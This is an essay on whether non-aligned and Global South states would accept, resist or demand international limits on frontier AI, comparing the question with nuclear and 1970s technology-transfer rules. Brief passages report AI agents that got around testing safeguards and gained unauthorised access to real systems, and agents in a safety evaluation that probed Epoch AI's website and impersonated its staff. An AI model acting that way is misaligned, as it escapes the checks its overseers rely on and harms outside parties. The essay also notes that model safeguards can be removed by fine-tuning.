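The claim that a few powers are drafting the rules is largely true. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) observes that the vast majority of states are not directly involved in the international discussion. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that states' involvement in the smaller forums varied with their economic status and interest in AI, while the UN's universal membership did not seem to limit participation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, says that a "club" of advanced states could create or deepen a global hierarchy, and notes the same criticism of the nuclear rules.

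The drafters can answer that a treaty binds only the states that join it. Small groups also draft faster, and outsiders can still change the text, as Mexico and Sweden did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This answer is reasonable if states lose little by staying out, but much less convincing if members refuse to sell chips to non-members, because a government might then sign a text it dislikes just to keep its data centres running.

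The objection is fairly weak against a testing rule, because the European Union can require tests of models sold in Europe without limiting what Kenya does. Kenya might reasonably complain, though, that European evaluators won't look for failures in Swahili or in mobile payments. The objection is strongest against a worldwide limit on development, because that would restrict what Kenya could allow on its own territory.

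Export controls are harder to judge. They limit buyers in practice, but no general rule of international law obliges a country to sell its chips, so the complaint is more political than legal. The civil society *Joint statement* (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, 2026) goes further and declares that the whole emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". Non-aligned governments have been milder, perhaps because many of them buy the technology.

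### Safety as a pretext

Indian diplomats once suspected the nuclear powers of protecting a commercial monopoly. The suspicion carries over easily:

1. Restrictions on frontier AI would protect the leading countries' commercial and military advantage.
2. Those countries support restrictions that preserve their advantage and oppose ones that would reduce it.
3. If a government restricts AI only when it gains an advantage by doing so, safety is not its real reason.
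4. So other states need not treat the restrictions as safety measures.

American policy gives this argument some support. Kumar and Manning note that the 2025 export rule aimed partly to maintain AI leadership among the United States and its allies. Donald Trump's rejection of global regulation also fits the argument. The suspicion is not limited to non-aligned states, since Trump's adviser David Sacks made a similar charge against Amodei's plan.

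But a danger can be real even when the people warning of it have a selfish motive. A seat belt manufacturer would profit from a law requiring seat belts, and the belts would still save lives. It is more useful to ask whom a rule would burden. Amodei's waiting period would delay Anthropic and its American competitors by months, so it would be an odd way to protect their lead, unless it came with rules that slowed foreign rivals even more.

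A testing rule makes a poor pretext if the tests are public and the same for everyone, but a government could use secret results as a pretext to keep foreign models out of its market. A development limit is suspicious if it keeps countries in their current ranking in AI, and much less so if the leading countries have to slow down first.

The charge fits export controls best, although governments often admit that they want an advantage over a rival. In late November, Nvidia told manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as Washington tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, EconoTimes reported. Buyers there may have to wait because of a contest between two other countries. Chinese filings have linked a Shanghai site to one of Nvidia's GB300 systems, so Washington has a real enforcement problem, but it has little to do with whether a model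 trained in Southeast Asia would be safe.

### Foreign inspectors

The NAM has long opposed making the IAEA's stricter inspections compulsory, even though many of its members accept them. Inspections of data centres would raise similar issues:

1. To enforce a development limit, outsiders would have to inspect a country's data centres.
2. Those data centres may also hold government records, business secrets and military work.
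3. No state should have to expose such things to foreigners, especially if other states don't.
4. So a state may refuse the inspections.

Some proposals go this far. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats nuclear and chemical-weapons inspections as the best precedents for enforceable AI rules. In September 2026 the ministers of the Group of 77 reaffirmed national sovereignty and non-interference as general principles, which they could easily cite against such a plan.

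Monitoring built into the chips would avoid most visits, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that poorer countries could end up with verification equipment that they "can use but cannot govern". An Indian data centre might, for example, have to run monitoring software that only an American company could update. Fear of spying also has some basis, since American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

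But states accept limits on their sovereignty whenever they sign a treaty, and equal treatment makes those limits easier to accept. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same inspection rules to American, Chinese and Indian plants, and nearly every country belongs to it.

Inspectors looking for dangerous training runs would also have little to do in most non-aligned states, and would spend much of their time in the United States. Most developing countries have nowhere near the infrastructure for large data centres, according to *AI and the Global South*, a South Centre paper (Danish, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the efficiency assumed above, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two days.

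The objection to inspections is therefore serious for India and the Gulf states, which have large sites or plans for them, and mostly theoretical for Chad. It applies mainly to development limits, since under a testing rule evaluators would visit the developer. Export controls can also involve some monitoring, as in G42's case, but a buyer that dislikes the conditions can turn down the chips.

### Benefits that may not arrive

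Rich countries agreed to the Vienna science fund in 1979, then pledged only a fraction of its target. Governments that remember this could argue:

1. A state that accepts limits on AI would do so partly for the access, money or training on offer.
2. The limits would be enforceable, while the offers would be voluntary or vague.
3. Powerful states have often failed to keep voluntary or vague promises.
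4. So the state should expect to bear the limits without receiving the benefits.

The proposed funding is also small relative to the need. Danish cites a UN agency's estimate that getting everyone online by 2030 would take at least $2.6 trillion. In low-income countries, only 23% of people use the internet. The $3 billion AI fund proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres is about a thousandth of that sum, so many countries would lack the basics even if donors paid in full.

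Promises are sometimes kept. The ozone treaty's fund, with its fixed contributions, did pay out. Countries can also benefit without any promise. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks had fallen five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a clinic $100 today would cost $1 to $4 in two years. But lower prices would still not be the technology transfer that the G77 wants.

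A testing rule requires almost nothing of states without developers, so a broken promise would leave them no worse off. The objection about broken promises holds against a development limit if a state has given up a realistic plan to train its own models, but is weaker if the state never had such a plan. Export controls usually come without promises, except in licensed deals, which mostly help buyers who can pay.

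### Why might exposed states want stricter rules?

All five arguments treat limits mainly as a cost to non-aligned states. Many of these states could gain if the powers had to be more careful:

1. An accident or attack involving frontier AI could do serious harm in countries that had no part in causing it.
2. A country without frontier developers can't prevent this on its own.
3. Small and poor countries would often find it harder to recover.
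4. They would give up little if frontier developers had to slow down or take more care.
5. So they have reason to want stricter limits than the powers would choose for themselves.

The risk of harm across borders has some basis in recent events. The call published by the President of Finland in September cites AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. A small island may have one electricity company and a handful of banks, so a single serious attack could stop most of its economy.

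A delay in releasing a new model is worthwhile for a state if

p × L > G,

where p is the reduction in the chance of a disaster, L is what the disaster would cost that state, and G is what the state loses by waiting. Suppose a delay of 90 days makes a disaster less likely by one in a thousand, and the disaster would cost Barbados a year's national income. Then the delay is worthwhile if waiting costs Barbados less than a thousandth of that income, or about nine hours' worth. Washington would have to count its companies' lost profits and perhaps some military advantage as part of G, so it might reject a delay that Barbados wanted.

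These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of p. The argument's weakest point is the claim that poorer countries would give up little. If the new model were much better at diagnosis, a country with very few doctors might lose more from a delay than a rich one would. Nigeria, which has stressed AI's benefits, could reject only this premise and reach the opposite conclusion.

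Barbados has come closest to acting on the case for stricter rules. On 23 November it co-hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres asked governments to develop a framework with independent oversight, and to do so within a year. He called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported.

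The summit is only moderate evidence that exposed states want more restraint. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that a Finnish minister said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, so the language on control may not have come only from the South. The participants also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips and more investment in the Global South. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Mottley calls safety and inclusion inseparable because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people. Barbados thus seems to want both restraint and access.

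Small island states have been in a similar position on climate change. They campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C when many larger countries preferred 2°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 included the lower figure as an aim. But they couldn't make large emitters comply. In Barbados the day before the Bridgetown summit, Guterres lamented the collapse of the COP31 climate talks, according to allAfrica's *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome, Urges Climate Justice From Barbados* (2026).

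Vulnerable states may therefore have to wait for limits on frontier AI until the major powers feel vulnerable too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. On this view, the United States and China will accept limits when they fear each other's models, or their own, more than they fear falling behind.

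### One grievance, several responses

A government can believe any of the five objections and still choose between quite different policies. The table gives examples.

| Grievance | Refusal | Conditional acceptance | Demand for more restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limits are unequal | Reject any cap on training | Accept a cap that also covers the leaders' existing models | Ask the leaders to stop training larger models first |
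| Others wrote the rules | Stay out | Join in return for a vote on changes | Seek binding limits on the powers through the UN |
| Safety is a pretext | Treat the rules as trade barriers | Accept them if independent experts confirm the danger | Ask the powers to prove their sincerity by accepting the strictest rules |
| Inspections are intrusive | Keep inspectors out | Admit them if they also visit American and Chinese sites | Ask for inspections of frontier developers only |
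| The benefits won't arrive | Don't sign | Sign, but start complying when the money arrives | Ask for safety limits instead of promises of aid |

Whether a state can realistically build frontier models probably matters most when a rule limits development. India has the skills and the market to try, and the Gulf states have the money and energy. The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026) describes a planned supercomputer in India involving G42, an Abu Dhabi university, the American company Cerebras and an Indian research centre. Governments with such plans would have a strong reason to reject a low fixed threshold. A threshold that rose with the frontier, along with a vote on future changes, could bring them to conditional acceptance. An offer of chips without conditions from a rival power could push them back towards refusal.

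Most non-aligned states have no such prospects, so a cap on training would do them little direct harm. Their choice would depend more on how much they expected to gain from new models and how much they feared them. A government that expects cheap medical advice and sees little danger will probably oppose a slowdown. A cyberattack that closed its banks for a week could quickly change its mind, and would probably build more support for strict rules than another summit would.

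Ties to a great power could override all of this. A government that depends on Washington for chips may sign American-backed rules it considers unfair, while one that depends on Beijing may reject the same rules even if they would make its people safer.

Testing rules should meet the least resistance, because none of the five objections is strong against a public test that applies to every developer. Export controls will probably cause more anger but be harder to refuse, since exporters can impose them without the buyer's signature. A government that objects can vote against the controls at the UN, look for another supplier or bargain for an exemption, as India did with the nuclear exporters.

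## Where does the historical comparison fail?

Non-aligned states could revive most of their old objections, but their position has changed since 1968 or 1975. They can now download a good AI model for free, and they can be harmed when a model they have never used fails. Some of these differences make them less likely to resist a frontier AI regime, while others mainly change what they would resist.

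### A free supply from China

In the 1970s, a company that disliked one licence could look for another supplier, but most alternatives were also Western, and all of them charged. Several Chinese companies now publish the weights of their best AI models, so a government can run its own copy without permission from Washington or Beijing.

This alternative is recent. In SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scores about half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched OpenAI's seven-month-old GPT-4o.

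*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, but six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The 93-day figure may therefore understate Kimi's lag somewhat.

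Chinese models have many users in non-aligned states. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, and that DeepSeek had roughly half the market in Cuba and Belarus, where American services are scarce. Most of these users probably use DeepSeek's app, which the company could switch off. Singapore's national AI programme is more independent because in 2025 it built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on weights from Alibaba.

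For a while in 2026, the supply seemed to be running out. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, by the Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), describes more than two months before Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in which Chinese companies released only smaller, faster models. American companies and agencies were accusing them of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Some people took the lull as proof that Chinese developers were stuck once the Americans blocked distillation. 佘 replies that Moonshot improved its model anyway. One release can't show how much distillation had helped before, but it does suggest that better defences at Californian companies won't end the supply.

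If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, copies people had already downloaded would still work, but the best open-weight model still receiving updates would be American, and the lag would rise from 93 days to 177. If everyone stopped, the lag would grow by a day every day. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind.

The political loss would be greater than the technical one, because nearly all the remaining suppliers would be in the United States or allied countries. Neither power has tried to stop publication yet. China's draft export controls would simplify licensing for open-source releases. The American rule of January 2025, since abandoned, restricted the weights of closed models but did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open ones, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength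 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Free open-weight models weaken the complaint that the powers are denying AI to poorer countries. They also make it easier for a state to refuse to join a regime, since it would still have good models. Non-aligned states are therefore less likely to fight over access in general, but a proposal to restrict open weights could provoke more opposition from them than almost any other safety rule.

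### Anyone can copy a model, but few can build one

Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. If each one takes up four bits, or half a byte, the whole model comes to

3 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 terabytes,

which fits on a portable drive. To run the model, a computer has to hold the weights in its chips' memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 19 of them would just be enough, and three servers of eight chips each would leave some room to work. At $2.95 per chip-hour, those 24 chips would cost about $620,000 a year. They could serve a ministry, though not a whole country.

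Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, along with power, data and engineers who have done it before. Most governments could afford three servers, but very few could train a frontier model.

Smaller models need even less equipment. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

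A country with nuclear reactors but no enrichment plant had to keep buying fuel, and the seller could stop deliveries. A country that downloads an AI model's weights can keep using them without further supplies, and can adapt the model to its own languages and needs. That ability to adapt is a good part of what developing countries meant by technology transfer. But the weights don't contain the training data or the know-how to build a successor, so a country that relies on them still has to wait for someone else's next release.

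AI models are also much harder to inspect because they can be copied. An inspector can weigh uranium, but can't prove that a country has no second copy of a file. Once a model's weights are public, a control regime can do little about who has them, and has to regulate chips and training instead. These are the areas where the United States is strongest and most other states are weakest.

Compute is very unevenly spread. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they had identified, and China 15%. A team at Oxford found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. These figures are more than a year old, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year. More recent figures still show enormous differences between countries:

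- Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is the equivalent of roughly 105,000 H100s.
- The chips that Washington has allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy come to about 87,500 H100s, nearly as much as Horinger.
- In the third quarter of 2026 the American company Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, about 23 times G42's allowance.
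- Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the same quarter. At that rate it would get through the UN's proposed $3 billion AI fund in about four weeks.

The Emirates could therefore become a serious place to train models, if Washington keeps approving the sales. For nearly every other non-aligned state, free weights have made AI easy to use, but building it is still almost as hard as before. This makes a fight over access to models less likely and a fight over chips more likely.

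### Who got Claude Mythos?

Governments owned the weapons that the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with, whereas private companies own frontier models, as they owned the patents and know-how that the UNCTAD code dealt with. A foreign government that wants a frontier model has to deal with both the seller and the seller's government, as India had to in 2026.

In early April, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave roughly 50 organisations access so they could repair their software first. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

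India did not initially have access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Vision IAS's *India Seeks Fair Mythos Access* (2026) describes India's talks with American officials and Anthropic. Meanwhile, the Indian government told its cybersecurity agencies and financial sector to secure critical systems such as power grids and telecoms. China also seems to have sought access. At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access, and the company refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report.

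On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times named 14 of those countries, and India is the only NAM member on the list in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Sources told Metro Vaartha that fewer than ten Indian organisations were added, including government agencies. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* describes this as a notable step beyond NATO and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries.

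Up to then a company had been choosing its customers, which the UNCTAD code would hardly have changed.

The American government soon took over the choice of who got access. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use either. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

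Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised for years that remote access to software was generally not an export. No earlier licence requirement had covered every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

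The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved American organisations (Newsday, 2026). OpenAI had also limited a new model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. In September Anthropic was still offering the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations, and tbreak (2026) could not confirm any access for the United Arab Emirates. Mythos 5.2 came out in November, and security and life sciences organisations can apply for it, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

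American allies had the same problem. At the G7 summit in Evian, several governments asked the US commerce secretary for a "trusted partners" scheme, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. So countries had this grievance in June because they lacked the technology, whether or not they were non-aligned.

Two non-aligned countries reacted quite differently. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that frontier models were useful for areas such as cybersecurity and advanced research, but that capable models already existed for most purposes. It planned to use several suppliers and be "realistic" about export controls. India accounts for 5.8% of the use of Anthropic's Claude.ai, second only to the United States, and the order strengthened calls there for home-grown AI. One Indian investor said the order "completely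 changes things", according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*. The order covered only the two newest models, so it did not itself end the Indian organisations' access to Mythos Preview.

The comparison with the UNCTAD code therefore holds only for events up to 12 June. After that, the nuclear suppliers are a better match, although they needed several governments to agree, while Washington needed only one company to obey. Private ownership still matters because it gives other states companies to bargain with as well as Washington. India obtained access for itself without campaigning for all 120 members of the movement, and other governments will probably do the same, which makes a joint refusal of American rules less likely. But the June order also gave every government a good reason to resist a regime that would leave it dependent on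 American servers.

### What could non-aligned states withhold now?

Importers had few short-term substitutes for oil in 1973, yet developing countries gained little technology even with oil as leverage. The assets they have today look weaker as leverage over AI.

Minerals are the closest equivalent. DR Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled that year. But most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys, and an AI company could pay several times the old price with little effect on its costs. Indonesia did better with nickel. It banned exports of the raw ore in 2020, and foreign companies, mostly Chinese, built smelters there. The smelters brought industry and some know-how, but nothing that would help Indonesia train an AI model.

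China has much more power over the minerals that electronics need, including gallium and rare earths. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths. Within weeks, Washington suspended a new rule that extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing postponed its controls. A country that controls minerals can thus force a change in technology rules, but China is only an observer in the NAM.

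Energy and sites are a more promising source of leverage for a few states. The Gulf has money and cheap power, and Abu Dhabi plans a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, which would need about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. A host could cut the power or seize the buildings, much as governments once nationalised oil fields. But an oil field stays valuable after the foreigners leave, while chips age quickly and only a few companies make replacements. The AI company could also move much of its work to another country. Hosts also compete for these projects, so Malaysia might gain if the Emirates demanded too much.

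Data alone gives a government little bargaining power, because developers have already copied most of the public internet. A government could withhold its health records or local-language archives, but its own citizens would be the first to get worse models. Access to a large market gives it more bargaining power. India's share of Claude's users gives Anthropic a reason to lobby for India in Washington, while Nepal can't offer a comparable market.

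These assets make individual bargaining more likely and a joint boycott less likely. The Congolese, Emirati and Indian governments would be selling different things to different buyers, and most members of the movement have very little that an AI company needs.

### Why rival offers split the movement

Washington and Beijing both want these countries as customers. Tews (2025), in *Washington Working to Expand AI Globally*, sees the American export programme as an attempt to shape the world market before anyone else does. According to MeriTalk, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios presented the programme as part of the competition with China. China's offer includes free model weights, training places and a new international organisation in Shanghai.

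Countries also had rival offers during the Cold War. Egypt built the Aswan High Dam with Soviet money after the United States withdrew its offer of funding in 1956. But the Soviet Union had much less to offer a country that wanted modern civilian industry, which is one reason the UNCTAD talks concentrated on Western companies. China's best open-weight model, by contrast, is only a few months behind the best closed American models.

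A state that holds out for a joint deal gives up, or at least delays, whatever it could get alone. Holding out is worthwhile if

q × J > S,

where q is the chance that the joint campaign succeeds, J is what the state would gain from it, and S is the value of a separate offer. Suppose a common front could win a country technology worth $1 billion, with a 20% chance of success. The expected gain is $200 million, so an offer worth $300 million would tempt the country to leave. Each departure also lowers q for those who remain. When two powers are bidding, S rises for the states they most want, and these are usually the ones whose support a joint campaign needs most.

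The offers can also be hard to combine. G42 began removing Chinese equipment from its systems in 2023, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. A government that accepts similar conditions for its data centres would find it awkward to join a campaign against American chip controls.

Several commentators have called for more unity. García-Herrero and Dutta, in a June op-ed summarised by UDLAP's Observatorio Global in *The AI cold war needs a nonaligned movement*, warn that a politically neutral country could still run its banks and hospitals on one foreign power's technology. They want governments to find out which suppliers their most important services depend on. Sidgel (2026), in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, wants the Global South to agree on common positions before the next UN dialogue in 2027. Sidgel runs a digital rights group in Nepal and hopes the country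 will first improve its data protection and cybersecurity. Nepal's AI sector scores 0.68 out of 100 in an international index of AI readiness. The country could hardly have the same priorities as India, even if neither had a rival offer to consider.

The competition makes the movement as a whole less likely to resist. But a single state can refuse one power's rules more easily, because it can ask the other power for chips or models.

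### What falling costs do to a technology ban

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A country that can't afford to use a model today may be able to get the same help almost free before a treaty on the subject is ready.

Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely by test. *The Price of Progress* cites yearly falls of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold on two mathematics tests. The table shows how the price of work that costs $1 million now would change.

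| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $310,000 | $96,000 | $30,000 |
| 13-fold | $77,000 | $5,900 | $455 |
| 24.5-fold | $41,000 | $1,700 | $68 |

Nobody knows whether prices will keep falling at these rates, but the contrast with the past matters more than the differences between the rows. The superpowers took almost three years to get from the first American draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the General Assembly's vote. The UNCTAD negotiators spent nine years on their code without finishing it. Enriched uranium and licensed machinery did not get hundreds of times cheaper during those negotiations.

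Restrictions on AI models can also end quickly, whereas a patent can keep competitors out for twenty years. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released a public version of a Mythos-class model less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough. The public version cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

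Even a delay of months can do harm. Project Glasswing gave its partners a head start on attackers. A bank in Dhaka that gets the same model half a year later misses most of that benefit. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues more generally that developing countries need early warning and a chance to test models, because preparation is useful only before the danger arrives.

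Falling costs don't close the gap at the frontier either. The estimates are for the cost of using a model of fixed quality, while the cost of building the best model keeps rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023, and by late 2026 it was spending that much about every four days.

The speed of AI progress makes states less likely to resist a delay in the release of a new model if they believe the delay will be short. But it should make them warier of permanent rules, since they can't know which of today's frontier abilities will be ordinary tools by the time the rules apply.

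### Danger to countries that never bought it

A factory that made antibiotics under licence in Kenya posed almost no danger to Brazil. In 1984, gas from an American-controlled pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but nearly all of them lived near the plant, so the host country bore the danger.

AI can cause harm far from where it is used. Epoch AI reports that a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Researchers ran this as a test, but a criminal with the same weights could attack Firefox users in any country.

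Models can also cause trouble when no criminal is using them. In October 2026, AI agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI says they reached no private data. The incident was minor, but the agents had acted against an organisation that was not part of the test.

Protection can cross borders as well. Anthropic estimates that an attack on the software of most Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people. When a partner repairs a widely used program, its users in Lagos are safer too, even if nobody in Nigeria has access to Mythos. The repair doesn't protect programs that a Nigerian bank wrote for itself.

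Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison than the technologies of the NIEO. Many states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they wanted their neighbours to forgo nuclear weapons. With AI, the danger may come from a small gang using rented servers, so a neighbouring government's promise offers less protection. Controls on developers matter more because they can reduce the danger before a model spreads.

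This gives non-aligned states a reason to accept safety testing that they never had with industrial licences. It also complicates their support for open weights, because an attacker can use the same free model as a health ministry.

### AI beside the earlier cases

| Point | NIEO technologies | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI in 2026 | Effect on resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Mostly Western companies | A few states, which coordinated their sales from 1975 | American services and free Chinese weights | Less over access in general; more if a regime restricts open weights |
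| Object | Designs, equipment and know-how | Materials and plants that inspectors can count | Weights that anyone can copy; chips and skills that few have | Less over models, more over chips |
| Owners | Companies | Mostly governments | Companies, subject to their governments' orders | Less joint resistance; more distrust of American services |
| Leverage | Oil, which won little technology | The power to refuse a promise not to build weapons | Markets, energy and sites for a few states; little for most | More separate bargaining, less joint action |
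| Unity | Joint texts for over a decade | Divided in the votes of 1968 and in 1995 | Divided by rival offers from Washington and Beijing | Less by the movement, more by single states with an alternative |
| Speed | Patents and contracts that lasted for years | Decades to build an industry | Costs fall about 13-fold a year at fixed performance | Less against short delays, more against permanent rules |
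| Danger to other countries | Usually small | Very large | Cyberattacks already possible; the worst risks uncertain | Less against safety testing |

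## Does a frontier AI regime need their consent, and what terms would win it?

Most non-aligned states have no frontier developers and very few AI chips, so a frontier AI regime may not need their consent. The United States and China could restrain nearly every frontier developer without any member of the movement signing an agreement. Whether that would be enough depends on the rule and on how long the two countries keep their lead.

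### Four ways a bystander could matter

In 2023, most research on AI rules focused on the United States, China and Europe. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, thought this was a mistake. They argued that countries such as India and Singapore could affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe through their data centres, programmers, low-paid data workers and role in making international rules. Three years later, some of these four arguments hold up much better than others.

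They expected developers to train powerful models in developing countries' data centres. India already had a supercomputer ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft each planned more than a gigawatt of capacity there. They also used an estimate that a data centre needed at least 10 megawatts to house an AI supercomputer. That much power would run about 7,000 H100s, which would need more than a year to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Most of the sites they had in mind are therefore too small for frontier training today, but Abu Dhabi's planned campus would be 500 times the 10-megawatt minimum.

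A host government could fine companies that failed to report large training runs, or send inspectors without warning. But Abungu and colleagues conceded that American regulation was "probably the key way" to control companies headquartered in the United States. They also thought India was unlikely to lose access to the best chips. In January 2025 Washington published a rule that would have capped India's purchases of them, but it never took effect.

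The argument about **human feedback** has weakened the most. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Many of these workers were in Kenya, Uganda and India, and one company reportedly paid Kenyans $13 to $16 a day. The paper suggested that higher minimum wages and taxes would make powerful models more expensive to build. But if a developer needed 10,000 such workers for 250 days a year at $16 a day, doubling their pay would add $40 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on computing every nine hours in late 2026. Better pay would help the workers but would hardly slow a training run, partly because developers can also use AI models to do some of the comparing, as the paper recognised.

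**Fine-tuning**, or training a model further for a new purpose, has become a more serious concern. One example from 2023 was Vicuna, a chatbot researchers made by training Meta's open model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. Tests suggested that such imitations copied ChatGPT's style better than its abilities. Now anyone can start from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only about three months behind the frontier. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta could remove its safeguards on a few rented servers, and the local government would probably never know. That government's consent to a treaty would therefore do little to prevent this. The publisher or its government has a much better chance to act before the weights are released.

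The paper based its argument about international rules on history, including the recognition India and its allies had won in the Paris climate agreement that rich countries should do more. It also credited the NAM with having "significantly democratized" the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is generous, since many of the promises of 1995 went unfulfilled. It made a better point in warning that developing countries would come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development. In 2026 India built a summit around access to AI, and Nigeria's president dismissed "paranoia" about it. Neither country could have stopped Washington from regulating its own companies, but both made it harder to win support at the UN for limits on AI.

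### Could Washington and Beijing do it alone?

In 2025 the United States and China had about 90% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply most of the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that neither country makes itself. If these six governments agreed on a rule for new frontier models, nobody else could easily build a model that broke it.

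Even supporters of broad institutions accept part of this argument. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, think small groups of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that starting this way could make it harder to enlist other states later.

| Rule | Would a few powers be enough? | Who else would have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
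| Testing before release | Yes, for nearly all frontier models | Hardly anyone |
| A short delay at the frontier | Yes, while they keep their lead | States with enough chips to host a developer that wants to avoid it |
| A permanent cap on training | Only for some years | India and the Gulf states first, then many others |
| Export controls on chips | Yes, for direct sales | States through which buyers smuggle chips |
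| Inspection of data centres | No | Every state with a large site |
| Limits on open weights | Mostly, before release | Police in any country where people misuse them |

The case for acting alone is strongest for testing. It is weaker for a permanent cap, because the cost of a given training run falls by about a third each year, and for controlling chips that have already left the exporting country. Washington can refuse to sell chips to a Malaysian company, but it needs Malaysian customs officers to help stop chips already sold there from going on to China. Without their help, it may have to cut off honest buyers too, at some cost to Nvidia.

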